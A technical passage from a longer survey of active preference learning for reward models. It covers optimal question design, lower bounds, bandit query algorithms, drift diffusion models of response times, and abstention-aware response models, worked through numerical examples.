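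With a 5% chance of failure, the right-hand side is 2.12. In the cup example, one possible θ′ leaves the first weight at 2 and moves the second from 0.25 to just below zero. The two rewards make the same prediction for the clear question, so its answers provide no evidence to distinguish them. For the near-tie, the two rewards give probabilities of 0.56 and 0.50, and each answer provides 0.00775 of evidence on average. Any reliable method therefore needs about 274 answers to the near-tie. To rule out a reversed first weight, it needs only about 6 answers to the clear question.

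### From one alternative to all of them

The choice of alternative affects how strong the bound is. Kaufmann and colleagues show this for two normal distributions with the same known variance σ² and means that differ by Δ. Moving one mean past the other gives a lower bound of order 4σ²/Δ², while moving both means until they meet in the middle gives 8σ²/Δ², which a known method achieves. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) therefore combines several alternatives in a single bound.

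Zhao and Jun do the same for preferences. Let πᵢ be the share of answers that a method collects on question i. The transportation lemma has to hold for every θ′ that reverses a pair, including the one that these shares are worst at ruling out. Even the best shares therefore leave an expected number of answers of at least

ln(1/(2.4δ)) × min over π, max over θ′, of 1 / Σᵢ πᵢ KL(pᵢ‖pᵢ′).

The lower bound is now a design problem. The designer chooses each question's share of the answers, and an adversary then picks the reversing reward that is hardest to detect. In the cup example, each question measures its own weight, so the bound is the sum of the two requirements. It comes to 280 answers, with 98% of them on the near-tie.

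If the questions share features, one answer can help rule out several alternatives, and the minimum takes this into account. But computing the minimum requires the true weights and, for each pair in the pool, a separate search for the θ′ that is hardest to rule out.

### Dividing the variance by the squared margin

Zhao and Jun reach a simpler objective by way of confidence intervals. With the information matrix M(π) from the optimal-design criteria, the estimated margin of a pair z has a standard error of √(zᵀM⁻¹z/n) after n answers. The order is settled when some fixed multiple c of this standard error is smaller than the margin, so n has to exceed c²zᵀM⁻¹z/(zᵀθ)². The design should make the largest of these requirements as small as possible:

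ρ* = min over π, max over z, of zᵀM(π)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)².

The numerator is the variance that G-optimal design minimises, and dividing it by the squared margin changes the design only if the margins differ.

In the cup example, let π be the share of questions that are the clear one. The two ratios are 1/(0.105 × 4π) = 2.38/π for the clear question and 1/(0.246 × 0.0625(1 − π)) = 65/(1 − π) for the near-tie. The larger ratio is smallest when the two are equal, which happens when the near-tie gets about 96% of the questions and both ratios are 67. The table compares this sign-oriented design with the earlier ones. Its last column applies the KL bound to each split, with a 5% chance of failure.

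| Split, (1,0) to (0,1) | Largest variance divided by squared margin | Answers until both margins are two standard errors from zero | Fewest answers any reliable method needs with this split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30, G-optimal | 217 | 867 | 912 |
| 50/50, D-optimal | 130 | 520 | 547 |
| 4/96, sign-oriented | 67 | 270 | 284 |

The sign-oriented design needs about half as many answers as the D-optimal one and less than a third as many as the G-optimal one. Its total is within 2% of 280, the lower bound for any split.

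A sign-oriented design doesn't always include a question about the near-tie itself. Suppose the pool also contains (0,2), which gives nearly four times as much information about the same weight. The best design then leaves out (0,1), and ρ* falls from 67 to 19. The denominator determines which pairs need precise estimates, but the questions that provide those estimates depend on the information matrix. This distinction matters if people answer near-ties less consistently than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

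### Warm-up and elimination

The objective depends on the true weights, both through the margins and through the logistic weights in M. Zhao and Jun's algorithm replaces them with estimates that improve from round to round:

1. Ask a first set of questions from a G-optimal design that ignores the logistic weights, and fit the reward.
2. Set a target precision ε, starting at 1.
3. Use the latest fit to compute the logistic weights, and find the design that best measures the pairs whose order is still open.
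4. Ask enough questions to estimate the margin of every open pair to within ε, and fit the reward to this round's answers alone.
5. Remove every pair whose estimated margin is larger than ε in either direction. Its interval excludes zero, so its order is settled.
6. Halve ε and return to step 3 until no pair is left.
7. Ask all the questions from steps 3 to 6 again, and fit the final reward to the new answers.

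With high probability, each round removes every remaining pair whose true margin is more than 2ε. In the cup example, the clear pair is removed by the second round and the near-tie by the fifth. Halving ε roughly quadruples the number of answers needed for the pairs that remain, so most of the answers collected in the main phase are about the pairs with the smallest margins.

The warm-up is needed because poor estimates of the logistic weights would make every later design worse. It must be long enough to bring the estimated information matrix within a factor of three of the true one for every possible design. To calculate that length, the developer must know a lower limit κ₀ on the logistic weights, which means knowing the largest margin before asking anyone. A cautious guess makes the warm-up much longer, by a factor of about 16 if the developer assumes that margins may reach 5 when they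 only reach 2.

Step 7 is needed because the confidence interval requires a fixed design, which each round has but the pooled rounds do not. After step 6 the algorithm already has the order of every pair, because the fit in each round correctly orders the pairs removed in that round. Repeating the questions provides a single reward function that orders all the pairs and can also score new responses. Zhao and Jun's count of the answers includes the warm-up and the rounds but leaves out these repeats, which at most double the total. The new answers also have to be independent of the first ones. If the same respondents give the same answers again, the new data depend on the earlier rounds just as the old data did, and the guarantee no longer holds.

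### How close the algorithm comes to the lower bound

Zhao and Jun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of answers is at most a constant times

ℓL(ρ* + ρ₀) + dγL/κ₀,

plus a small allowance for rounding. Here ℓ is the number of rounds, which grows with the logarithm of one over the smallest margin. L is a logarithm that depends on the size of the pool and on δ, and γ is 64 times a sum of d ln 6 and another logarithm. The term ρ₀ is 3γ times the smallest worst-case variance that any design can achieve over the pool. They describe this as the first instance-dependent label-complexity guarantee for active preference learning.

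The term with ρ* dominates only when some margins are very small. In the cup example with a 5% chance of failure, γ is about 510, so ρ₀ is about 21,000, while ρ* is 67. The near-tie's margin would have to shrink from 0.25 to about 0.014 for ρ* to equal ρ₀. The warm-up alone takes at least 168,000 answers by the algorithm's formula, while the lower bound for the problem is 280. The theorem therefore describes how the number of answers grows as margins shrink, but it is no use for deciding how many answers to collect.

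To compare ρ* with the KL bound, Zhao and Jun look for the smallest change in the weights that reverses a given pair. Two facts about the logistic link are enough. When the log-odds of a question change from a to b, the KL divergence is at most (a − b)²/8, because the slope of the link never exceeds 1/4. And if no true log-odds exceed B, every logistic weight is at least κ_B, the slope of the link at B. Together they show that the KL bound is at least

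8κ_B ρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)).

Therefore, no reliable method can improve on ρ* by more than a constant factor, which depends on the largest log-odds. The value of 8κ_B is 0.84 when the log-odds are at most 2 and 0.053 when they are at most 5, so in the second case the true requirement could in principle be 19 times smaller than ρ*. The inequality is often pessimistic. In the cup example, the KL bound is 1.96ρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)), because nearly all the evidence comes from a near-tie, where the logistic weight is close to its maximum.

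Both bounds assume that some set of weights reproduces people's choice probabilities exactly. When the features come from a frozen language model, a linear function of its internal representation has to capture everything people care about. If it doesn't, there may be no weights that order every pair correctly, and the algorithm can assign high confidence to a wrong order.

Exact ties also break the guarantee, because ρ* becomes infinite and the elimination never finishes. Very close pairs can require a very large number of answers. If the smaller weight in the cup example were 0.025 instead of 0.25, determining its sign to two standard errors would take about 25,600 answers, and getting it wrong would lose only 0.025 units of reward. A developer can avoid collecting so many answers by stopping once ε is smaller than any difference that matters, but then the algorithm no longer guarantees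 the order of the remaining pairs.

### A greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also give a simpler rule, which needs neither an optimisation over designs nor a known limit on the slope. At each step, it asks about the pair with the largest value of

D(z) − |zᵀθ̂|,

where D is half the width of the confidence interval and zᵀθ̂ is the estimated margin. This is the amount by which the interval still has to shrink before it excludes zero. Once the order of a pair is settled, its value is negative, and the rule turns to other pairs for as long as any order remains open.

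Suppose each question in the cup example has received 20 answers, the estimates are exact, and D is two standard errors. For the clear question, D is 1.38 and the margin is 2, so the value is −0.62. For the near-tie, D is 0.90 and the margin is 0.25, so the value is 0.65. The greedy rule therefore chooses the near-tie, while a rule based only on uncertainty would choose the clear question because its interval is wider.

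A larger example shows how many questions this can save. There are d questions, each about a different weight, and all the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The rule of Das et al., which picks the most uncertain pair, keeps the variances equal and so divides its questions almost evenly among the weights. The last weight needs order 1/ε² answers, so the others get about as many each, for a total of order d/ε². The greedy rule drops each of the others after a few answers, so its total is of order d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 10,000 and d + 1/ε² is 200.

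Zhao and Jun prove this only for the example and give no general bound on how many labels the greedy rule needs. The rule's intervals come from the theorem for fixed designs, but each question depends on earlier answers, so in practice D is a heuristic score.

### Tests on recorded and simulated preferences

Zhao and Jun's main experiment applies the greedy rule to Anthropic's helpful–harmless data, a public collection of human choices between chatbot responses. They froze a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and learned only a linear reward on top of its representations. They compared the greedy rule with random sampling, uncertainty sampling, the rule of Das et al., greedy D-optimal design and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and asks about the first one that still looks uncertain. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, received the recorded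 labels and refitted the reward. They averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than the five other methods. D-optimal design did well early on and then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun expected this pattern because D(z) resembles the criterion for D-optimal design and |zᵀθ̂| is the criterion for uncertainty sampling. They say D-optimal design did worse later because it ignores the labels. That explanation is doubtful, since the version they define computes its logistic weights from the current fit, which depends on the labels. On Nectar, the dataset of ranked chatbot answers, the greedy rule led only early on, and uncertainty sampling later matched it.

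Held-out accuracy is also an indirect test of the theory. The theorem is about ordering every pair correctly, including near-ties, but even a perfect reward would predict only 56% of the answers to the near-tie in the cup example. Ordering near-ties correctly therefore raises accuracy only a little, although it takes most of the questions. The dataset has one label for each pair, so the experiment couldn't test the effect of repeating a question.

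A second test measured how well the learned rewards pick responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight responses, and each learned reward was used to pick one. Two larger reward models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, then scored the picks. At all three labelling budgets, both gave higher average scores to the responses picked with the greedy rule's reward than to those picked with any other method's reward. The advantage was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. No people judged these responses, so the test measures agreement with other reward models.

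The elimination algorithm was tested only in simulation, in a modified version that used 75 answers for its warm-up and pooled the answers from all rounds, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover it. The pool had 100 questions and 15 features. Sixty questions had margins between 0.61 and 1, and the other 40 had margins between 0.045 and 0.09 and depended on only two combinations of weights. After both 10,048 and 20,000 answers, the algorithm had settled the order of more pairs than any of its five rivals, judged by whether an estimated interval excluded zero. The simulation favours the algorithm, because it measures success by the quantity the algorithm is designed to improve, and the answers follow the assumed response model exactly. But it does show why always asking about the closest pair is a bad rule. Uncertainty sampling, which follows that rule, did much worse than the other methods.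 It kept asking about the hard pairs and learned little about the other 13 combinations of weights, so many easy pairs still had wide intervals.

### Regret and the number of questions

In the cup example, 260 of the 270 answers go toward determining a preference worth only 0.25 units of reward. A method that aims to order every pair has to collect those answers. A system that acts while it learns can instead weigh the reward it would lose by guessing against the number of questions it would need to ask to learn the preference.

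Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues study this trade-off in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023). In each of T rounds, a new situation arrives, such as a user's prompt. The system picks two of A possible actions and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. Its regret is the total reward its actions lose compared with the best ones, including in rounds where it doesn't ask.

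The AURORA algorithm keeps every reward function that is consistent with the answers it has received. When a situation arrives, it lists the actions that are best under at least one of these functions. If there is only one such action, AURORA takes it without asking. Otherwise it picks two actions from the list and asks about them. It picks uniformly at random until its estimate of the accumulated regret reaches order √T, then favours the actions that look better.

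The gap Δ is the smallest advantage of the best action over any other in any situation. The eluder dimension d is roughly the length of the longest run of situations in which the earlier answers never settle the next one, and it is small for linear rewards. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the regret over T rounds is of order min(√T, d/Δ) and the number of questions is of order min(T, d²/Δ²). The powers of Δ arise because detecting a gap of Δ takes order 1/Δ² answers, and a wrong choice in each of those rounds loses about Δ, for a total of order 1/Δ.

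With 10,000 rounds, d = 10 and a gap of 0.5, these expressions give a regret of 20 with 400 questions. With a gap of 0.05, they give a regret of 100 with a question in every round, so the guarantee no longer implies any saving. AURORA doesn't need the gap as an input.

The lower bounds show that the dependence on Δ and T can't improve much. For any algorithm that keeps its worst-case regret to order √(AT), there is a problem with a gap of √(A/T) on which it asks order T questions, so no algorithm can guarantee both the best worst-case regret and few questions on every problem. The dependence on d isn't settled, and Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that their bound on the number of questions can be improved.

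A single gap that holds in every situation is a strong assumption for a system that receives thousands of different prompts. Sekhari and colleagues also prove a version without this assumption, in which the bound on the number of questions includes the square of the number of rounds whose gap is at most some threshold. If 100 of 10,000 rounds have gaps that small, the square is 10,000, so with only a few actions the bound allows a question in every round. This is an upper bound, and the algorithm may ask far fewer questions in practice.

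For tasks that take H steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step, which multiplies both bounds by H. The expert compares two actions by how well things would go if the expert took over afterwards. A system that learns to take the better action at every step can outperform the expert. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) develops active questioning for reinforcement learning more generally. Its algorithm draws reward models at random so that deciding when to ask stays computationally feasible.

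The number of actions, A, is a more serious obstacle for language models. The gap-dependent bounds contain a factor of A² for the regret and A³ for the number of questions, so ten actions multiply the bound on questions by 1,000. If every possible response counts as an action, A is extremely large. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) argues that this dependence limits the algorithm's practical use.

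## Using response times in the design

The methods so far use only which option a person chose. Software can also record how long each choice took, with no extra effort. People tend to answer faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response time is evidence about the size of the margin, which a single choice barely reveals. Response times also affect the budget, because near-ties take longer to answer and fewer of them fit into a fixed number of hours.

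### The drift diffusion model

The standard model of choices and times is the drift diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in psychology in 1978. It treats a decision as a random walk:

1. The person first takes in the question, which uses up the non-decision time.
2. Evidence then builds up from zero. It moves at an average speed v, the drift, which is proportional to the margin. Random noise with a variance of 1 per second pushes it up and down.
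3. If the evidence reaches an upper barrier at +a, the person chooses option A. If it reaches the lower barrier at −a first, the person chooses B.
4. The decision time T ends at that moment. The response time is T plus the non-decision time.

A single random path therefore determines both the answer and the time. A cautious person has higher barriers, which make the answers slower and more consistent. The model gives

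P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e⁻²ᵃᵛ) and E[T] = (a/v) tanh(av),

where tanh(av) is the probability of choosing A minus the probability of choosing B. With no drift, the mean decision time is a². The second formula follows from the first. The evidence ends at +a or −a, so its average final value is a tanh(av). The noise averages out to zero, so this value must also equal the drift multiplied by the mean decision time.

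The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with log-odds of 2av, so a developer who ignores response times is left using the standard response model. The scale is a convention. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, puts the barriers at ±½, which makes the log-odds equal to the drift. With barriers at ±1, the margins of 2 and 0.25 in the cup example become drifts of 1 and 0.125. The average decision time is then 0.76 seconds for the clear question and 0.99 seconds for the near-tie.

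The evidence for this model in choices based on personal value is encouraging but mixed. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which a diffusion model predicted choice probabilities more accurately than a logistic model. It also describes variants that psychologists and economists developed to account for what the simple version leaves out. For example, the simple version implies that choices for and against a person's preference take equally long, but in experiments the times differ. In some variants, the drift changes as the person's gaze moves between the options. In another, the barriers move closer together over time, so people settle for less evidence the longer they have thought.

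### Dividing the mean choice by the mean time

Li and colleagues were the first to use response times in choosing questions for a preference-based bandit. In their example, an online shop asks whether a user wants to buy or skip each product. Most users skip almost everything, so their choices don't distinguish products they mildly dislike from those they would never consider, but a quicker rejection suggests a stronger dislike.

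The estimator codes each choice as +1 or −1. The mean choice is then tanh(av), and dividing it by the mean decision time gives v/a. In the cup example, this ratio is 0.76/0.76 = 1 for the clear question and 0.124/0.995 = 0.125 for the near-tie. Ordinary linear regression on the ratios from all the questions gives the reward weights divided by a, which is enough to rank the options.

Interruptions can distort the ratio badly. Suppose a person answers the clear question 20 times, with a total decision time of 15 seconds. If they look away for 60 seconds during one answer, the estimated drift falls from 1 to 0.2, even though their choices have not changed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attention varies among crowdworkers and suggest using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times. Cut-offs can also remove the worst cases. For one dataset, Li and colleagues followed earlier work in excluding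 answers with response times below 0.2 seconds or more than five standard deviations above the mean.

A change in caution is harder to filter out. If a tired person's barrier falls from 1 to 0.7, the ratio v/a for the clear question rises from 1 to 1.43, as if the preference had become stronger, but the log-odds fall from 2 to 1.4, as if it had weakened. A developer who repeats some questions could detect the change, because dividing the log-odds by twice the ratio gives a².

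### How much a timed answer is worth

Without response times, the Fisher information that one answer gives about the drift is a²(1 − tanh²(av)), which is proportional to p(1 − p). Li and colleagues compare this with the weight in their theorem, which is the smallest mean decision time of any question in the sample. That weight comes from an upper bound on the variance and can be lower than the choice-only weight for near-ties, so they draw no theoretical conclusion about those questions.

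An exact calculation is possible if the barrier and the non-decision time are known. Let c be the choice, coded as +1 or −1. A standard result on Brownian motion gives the log-likelihood of an answer and its decision time as

acv − v²T/2 + terms that do not depend on v.

The log-likelihood has slope ac − vT in v and second derivative −T, so the Fisher information of a timed answer is the mean decision time, E[T]. Setting the total slope to zero gives the estimate aΣc/ΣT, which is Li and colleagues' ratio multiplied by a. Their estimator is therefore the maximum-likelihood one for a single question, and its large-sample variance, which appears in their proof, matches this information. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) also uses a quadratic loss whose coefficients come from the choice and the time.

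The table uses barriers at ±1 and adds a very clear question with a margin of 5.

| Drift | P(better option chosen) | Information from the choice | Information from choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 | 0.993 | 0.027 | 0.39 |

Response time adds almost no information for the near-tie question. It nearly doubles the information from the clear question and increases it about 15-fold for the very clear one.

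To use response times in the design, we replace the logistic weights in the information matrix with mean decision times. This changes the G-optimal split between the clear question and the near-tie from 70/30 to 57/43. It also makes the weights depend much less on the unknown reward. Across the three drifts in the table, the weights differ by a factor of 37 without response times and 2.5 with them. Leaving the weights out, or basing them on a poor early estimate, therefore does much less harm.

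Using response times also changes how different the two options should be. Doubling the contrast of the clear question from (1,0) to (2,0) reduces the information about the first reward weight by a third if only choices are used, but raises it from 0.76 to 1.93 if response times are used too. Under the model, a larger contrast always helps, because the decision time keeps getting shorter after the choice has become almost certain. In practice there must be a limit, because people need a minimum time to press a button and software can't reliably measure tiny differences in decision time.

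In the cup example, using response times hardly reduces the number of answers needed to order every pair correctly. The clear question needs about 5 answers instead of 10, but the near-tie needs 257 instead of 260.

The saving from response times is much larger when the system cannot ask about a near-tie directly. Suppose the shop can compare each snack only with a fixed reference, and a user's drifts towards two snacks over the reference are 2 and 2.5. The user then picks them over the reference 98.2% and 99.3% of the time. To separate the two snacks by two standard errors, the shop needs about 828 answers per snack if it uses choices alone, but about 74 if it also uses response times. If it could ask the user to choose between the two snacks, 20 answers would be enough even without response times.

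### Near-ties under a time budget

When response times are recorded, the information an answer gives about its question's drift equals the question's mean decision time, so every question yields the same information about its own drift per second of decision time. A near-tie is more informative per answer only because it takes longer. If the budget consists entirely of decision time, the information matrix per second is Σᵢ τᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ, where τᵢ is question i's share of the time and zᵢ is its feature difference. This matrix no longer depends on the unknown reward, so choosing the shares is an ordinary linear design problem and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz equivalence theorem applies. In the cup example, the D- and G-optimal designs both spend half the decision time on each question.

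People also have to read the question before they decide. If reading takes a fixed R seconds, the information per second becomes E[T]/(R + E[T]). This follows directly from the formulas but is not a result from Li and colleagues. The table shows how much more information per second the near-tie gives than the clear question.

| Fixed reading time | Choices alone | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
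| none | 1.80 times | 1.00 times |
| 0.75 seconds | 2.03 times | 1.13 times |
| 20 seconds | 2.32 times | 1.29 times |

When people spend most of their time reading, all questions take about equally long, so the question that is most informative per answer is also the most informative per second. Near-ties are then more informative than the clear question again, but by at most 31% when the analysis uses response times as well as answers. If text length is related to how close the comparison is, the designer has to use a separate reading time R for each question.

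Li and colleagues tested two designs for finding the best option within a budget measured in seconds. Their algorithm divides the time into phases. In each phase, it draws questions at random from the design until that phase's time runs out, estimates the reward and drops the options with the lowest estimated scores. One design is transductive and treats all questions as equally informative. The other weights each question by the logistic slope at the previous phase's estimate, which is meant to favour near-ties.

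They built the test from three datasets of human choices and times:

- 42 participants chose between gambles, each with an equal chance of one of two foods.
- 31 participants said yes or no to each of 17 snacks compared with a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack.
- 39 participants chose between pairs of snacks.

Li and colleagues fitted a diffusion model with a linear reward to each participant's data, then used it to simulate answers and response times, with 300 runs for each method and budget. No person answered a question that the algorithm had chosen. The simulated respondents also had constant barriers and never got distracted, so the test shows how much response times help if the model is right.

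Using response times with the transductive design consistently lowered the probability of picking the wrong option. The design meant to favour near-ties used only choices, and it did worse than the transductive design, whether or not the latter used response times. The near-tie design had done better in an earlier simulation with moderately strong preferences, but in that simulation Li and colleagues gave it the true reward and fixed the number of questions at 50, ignoring how long each took.

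They attribute the reversal to longer response times and unreliable early estimates. The longer response times probably explain little of it, because the near-tie in the cup example still gives more information per second even when only choices are used. If the designer can vary the contrast of a single feature, the best margin is about 2.4 when the budget is a number of answers and about 3.0 when it is total decision time. Using 2.4 in the second case loses only 6% of the information. Poor early estimates, the usual weakness of plug-in designs, are a more likely cause.

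The yes-or-no snack data are also a poor test of asking about near-ties. Each snack in that dataset has its own reward weight, which only one question measures. To estimate every weight equally well, the design has to ask most often about the clearest preferences, as in the 70/30 split for the cup example. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues intended.

### Rewards that are not linear

Li and colleagues' estimator averages the times for each question, so it works best when people answer each question several times. Preference data for language models often have only one answer per pair, and the reward model is usually a neural network. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts the method to this setting.

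Let r(x) be the drift for pair x, t(x) its mean decision time and y the choice coded as +1 or −1. With barriers at ±1, the mean of y is r(x)t(x). A developer could therefore fit a model of the times and then choose r to minimise the average of (y − r(x)t(x))². But if the fitted times are 10% too long, the drifts come out 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues instead minimise the average of

(y − (T − t(x))r̃(x) − r(x)t(x))²,

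where r̃ is a rough first estimate of the reward, for example from logistic regression. If t(x) is too large by δ, the last term inside the square changes by −r(x)δ and the middle term by +r̃(x)δ. The two changes nearly cancel as long as r̃ is close to r. In the example, if the rough reward is 10% too small, the error in the final estimate falls from 9% to 0.9%. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal, because small errors in the supporting estimates have no first-order effect on the quantity of interest.

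For linear rewards, the estimator that uses response times provably never has a higher large-sample variance than logistic regression. As the true weights grow, its variance grows only linearly, while that of logistic regression grows exponentially. For a single question, its variance is 1/E[T] per answer, where T is the response time, which is the smallest possible according to the Fisher information. The result doesn't require the developer to choose the questions, so it applies to existing datasets that include response times.

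For more general rewards, including neural networks, the squared error has two parts. One depends on how hard the reward is to fit. The other shrinks with up to the fourth power of the errors in r̃ and t. When the barrier is unknown, a second version of the loss learns r/a.

They also state that a small error in the assumed non-decision time has only a higher-order effect, but a direct check contradicts this. If the developer subtracts ε seconds too little, every recorded decision time is ε too long, and so is the fitted mean t(x). The two errors cancel in T − t(x), so the correction term does not correct for them, and the estimated drift is r·E[T]/(E[T] + ε). With an error of 0.2 seconds, the clear question's drift comes out as 0.79 instead of 1. The sign is still right, which may be why Li and colleagues found that using full response times instead of decision times made little difference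 to picking the best option. But their participants' average non-decision times were only about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds. With 20 seconds of unsubtracted reading time, a drift of 2.5 would look only 1.3 times as large as a drift of 1.

Sawarni and colleagues used random neural networks as the true reward and tried barriers from 0.5 to 2.5. Using response times reduced the mean squared error from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest barrier and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. Regret fell by 14% to 20%. The simpler loss without the correction had nearly the same regret, so most of the improvement in choosing options came from using response times rather than from the correction. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of images generated from people's text prompts. Response times again lowered error and regret, but an existing reward model supplied the true preferences and the diffusion model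 generated the choices and response times.

### Times from real people

Respondents differ in speed and some questions take longer to read, so a slow answer does not always mean a weak preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those from one annotator. Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger margins. It needs no barrier or non-decision time and assumes only that stronger preferences tend to produce faster answers within a group. Its drawback is that it ignores how much faster one answer is than another.

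On synthetic data with simulated response times and annotators of different speeds, the method of Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues needed 61% to 83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Shuffling the times removed the benefit, so the gain came from the times themselves. In their language-model experiments, they measured preference strength by how far annotators agreed with each other rather than by response times.

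Response times can also help when respondents want different things. Suppose 75% of people prefer A with a drift of 0.5 and 25% prefer B with a drift of 2. The average drift is 0.125 towards B, but A wins 55% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit to the pooled choices ranks A higher. Dividing the pooled mean choice by the pooled mean time gives the same wrong order.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by giving each answer a weight that depends on its response time. The researchers choose the weights so that, for a known barrier, a single timed answer is an unbiased estimate of that person's drift. Averaging over many anonymous people then gives the average drift, even if each person answers only once. When the barrier is unknown, they estimate it mainly from the fastest answers. They assume everyone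 shares the same barrier, which is doubtful for a mixed group of annotators.

A few people who click without reading could dominate the result, because the method gives more weight to faster answers. For fast answers with a barrier at b, the weight is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the decision time. With b = 1, a click after 0.1 seconds counts nine times as much as an answer after half a second. Careless clicks would also distort the estimate of the barrier.

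Echenique and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on recorded human choices between earlier and later rewards. It performed as well as a version that was given the barrier, while the estimate from choices alone had a bias that more data did not remove. The recorded choices and times came from people, so they are better evidence than a simulation. However, the dataset already existed, so the test does not show whether times help a system choose its next question, and the choices did not involve long texts.

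Separating reading time from decision time is much harder for long texts. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a difficult query, even with outliers removed to reduce the effect of breaks. They must have spent much of that time reading. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded where annotators looked while they compared chatbot answers. In one example, an annotator lingered on an odd claim about mayonnaise in the response they went on to choose. Reading and deciding overlap here, so subtracting a single reading time based on the word count can't separate them. The form of the question also affects response time. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), each additional option added seven times as much time to a full ranking as to picking one item.

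Even if reading and deciding were separate, unpredictable reading times could hide the signal. For the clear question in the cup example, the decision time adds 0.34 to the choice's information of 0.42. If reading times vary with a standard deviation of 3 seconds that the developer cannot predict, this addition falls to about 0.01, according to an approximation based on means and variances. More of the signal would remain if decisions about long responses take longer than a second, which they may. Developers would need to record the times to find out, but Echenique and colleagues note that the standard preference datasets for language models do not include them.

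## Questions that are hard for people to answer

Designs based on the Bradley–Terry model ask people about many near-ties, especially when the goal is to order every pair. But a person who sees little difference between two options may skip the question, guess or lose patience. Bıyık and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found difficult questions from robots frustrating and wanted a way to say they were unsure.

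The Bradley–Terry model already allows for wrong answers, but it underestimates how many answers are needed if people are even less consistent on close pairs than it predicts. If people picked the better option in the cup example's near-tie 53% of the time instead of 56%, settling the order would take about four times as many answers.

### How people answer close comparisons

*DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people can decide between similar videos of a four-legged robot walking. Five participants judged the same 105 pairs in random order. They chose which video in each pair came closer to a reference video of the target walk in body height and tilt, or answered "Can't decide". Each pair therefore had a right answer, and its difficulty depended on the gap between the two videos' distances from the target. Two videos can look quite different and still be hard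 to rank. For example, if the target height is 45 cm, a robot walking at 37 cm and one walking at 53 cm are equally far off.

Participants answered "Can't decide" for about 60% of the closest pairs. All five participants could decide every pair only when the gap was large, for example when one video matched the target and the other was off by about 11 cm and 6 degrees. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the closest pairs. The study is small, and it measured judgements of resemblance rather than personal preference. Participants could also weigh height against tilt as they liked, so some answers counted as errors may reflect different priorities.

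Market researchers have debated the same conflict since the 1990s. Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina argued in 1996 that choice experiments become more efficient when the options in each question have nearly equal utility, a property they called utility balance. In 2008, Jordan Louviere and colleagues reported that people answered statistically efficient designs less consistently. This can cancel the gain in efficiency, because information about the reward weights grows with the square of the rationality coefficient. A design that would give 50% more information at the same coefficient loses the whole gain if the coefficient falls by 18%. Near-ties are one possible cause of the lower consistency. Another is that an efficient design may make people trade off many attributes at once.

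### Letting people say they cannot tell

The simplest change to the response model adds a third answer. Rao and Kupper published a version in 1967. With u for the margin and δ for a threshold, it sets

P(A) = σ(u − δ), P(B) = σ(−u − δ), P(cannot tell) = 1 − P(A) − P(B).

When the threshold δ is zero, the model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. When δ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, people say they cannot tell on 60% of exact ties, which is about the rate for the closest pairs of robot videos. The table uses this threshold for the cup example and shows how much Fisher information one question gives about the margin. The figures are calculated from the formula, assuming δ is known.

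| Question | Forced choice | "Cannot tell" allowed and used in the fit | "Cannot tell" allowed but discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), margin 2 | 0.105 | 0.232 | 0.054 |
| (0,1), margin 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.257 | 0.248 |

Letting people decline to choose more than doubles the value of the clear question but hardly changes the value of the near-tie, even though people decline to choose on the near-tie 59% of the time. Nearly everyone who chooses on the clear question picks the same option, so the choices barely distinguish a margin of 2 from a margin of 3, but the abstention rate does. Response times help with clear questions for the same reason. A system that discards the abstentions loses this benefit and also overestimates the margins. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the remaining choices gives a margin of 0.40 instead of 0.25 for the near-tie and 2.99 instead of 2 for the clear question.

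If the system had to learn the threshold δ from the clear question alone, the information about that margin would fall from 0.232 to 0.096, slightly less than a forced choice gives. In practice many questions share one threshold, so the system soon learns it, unless respondents differ in how readily they abstain.

The table also assumes that people who would abstain still lean slightly towards the better option, and that forcing them to choose reveals this. They might just guess. In that case, for the closest robot videos, the 40% of people who decide would be right 80% of the time, but forcing everyone to choose would lower overall accuracy to 62%. Each question would then give about 0.04 bits of information on the right order, compared with 0.11 bits if people could abstain. A developer can find out which assumption holds by letting people abstain, then asking those who did to choose anyway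 and checking whether their choices beat chance.

### Pairs that are too far apart

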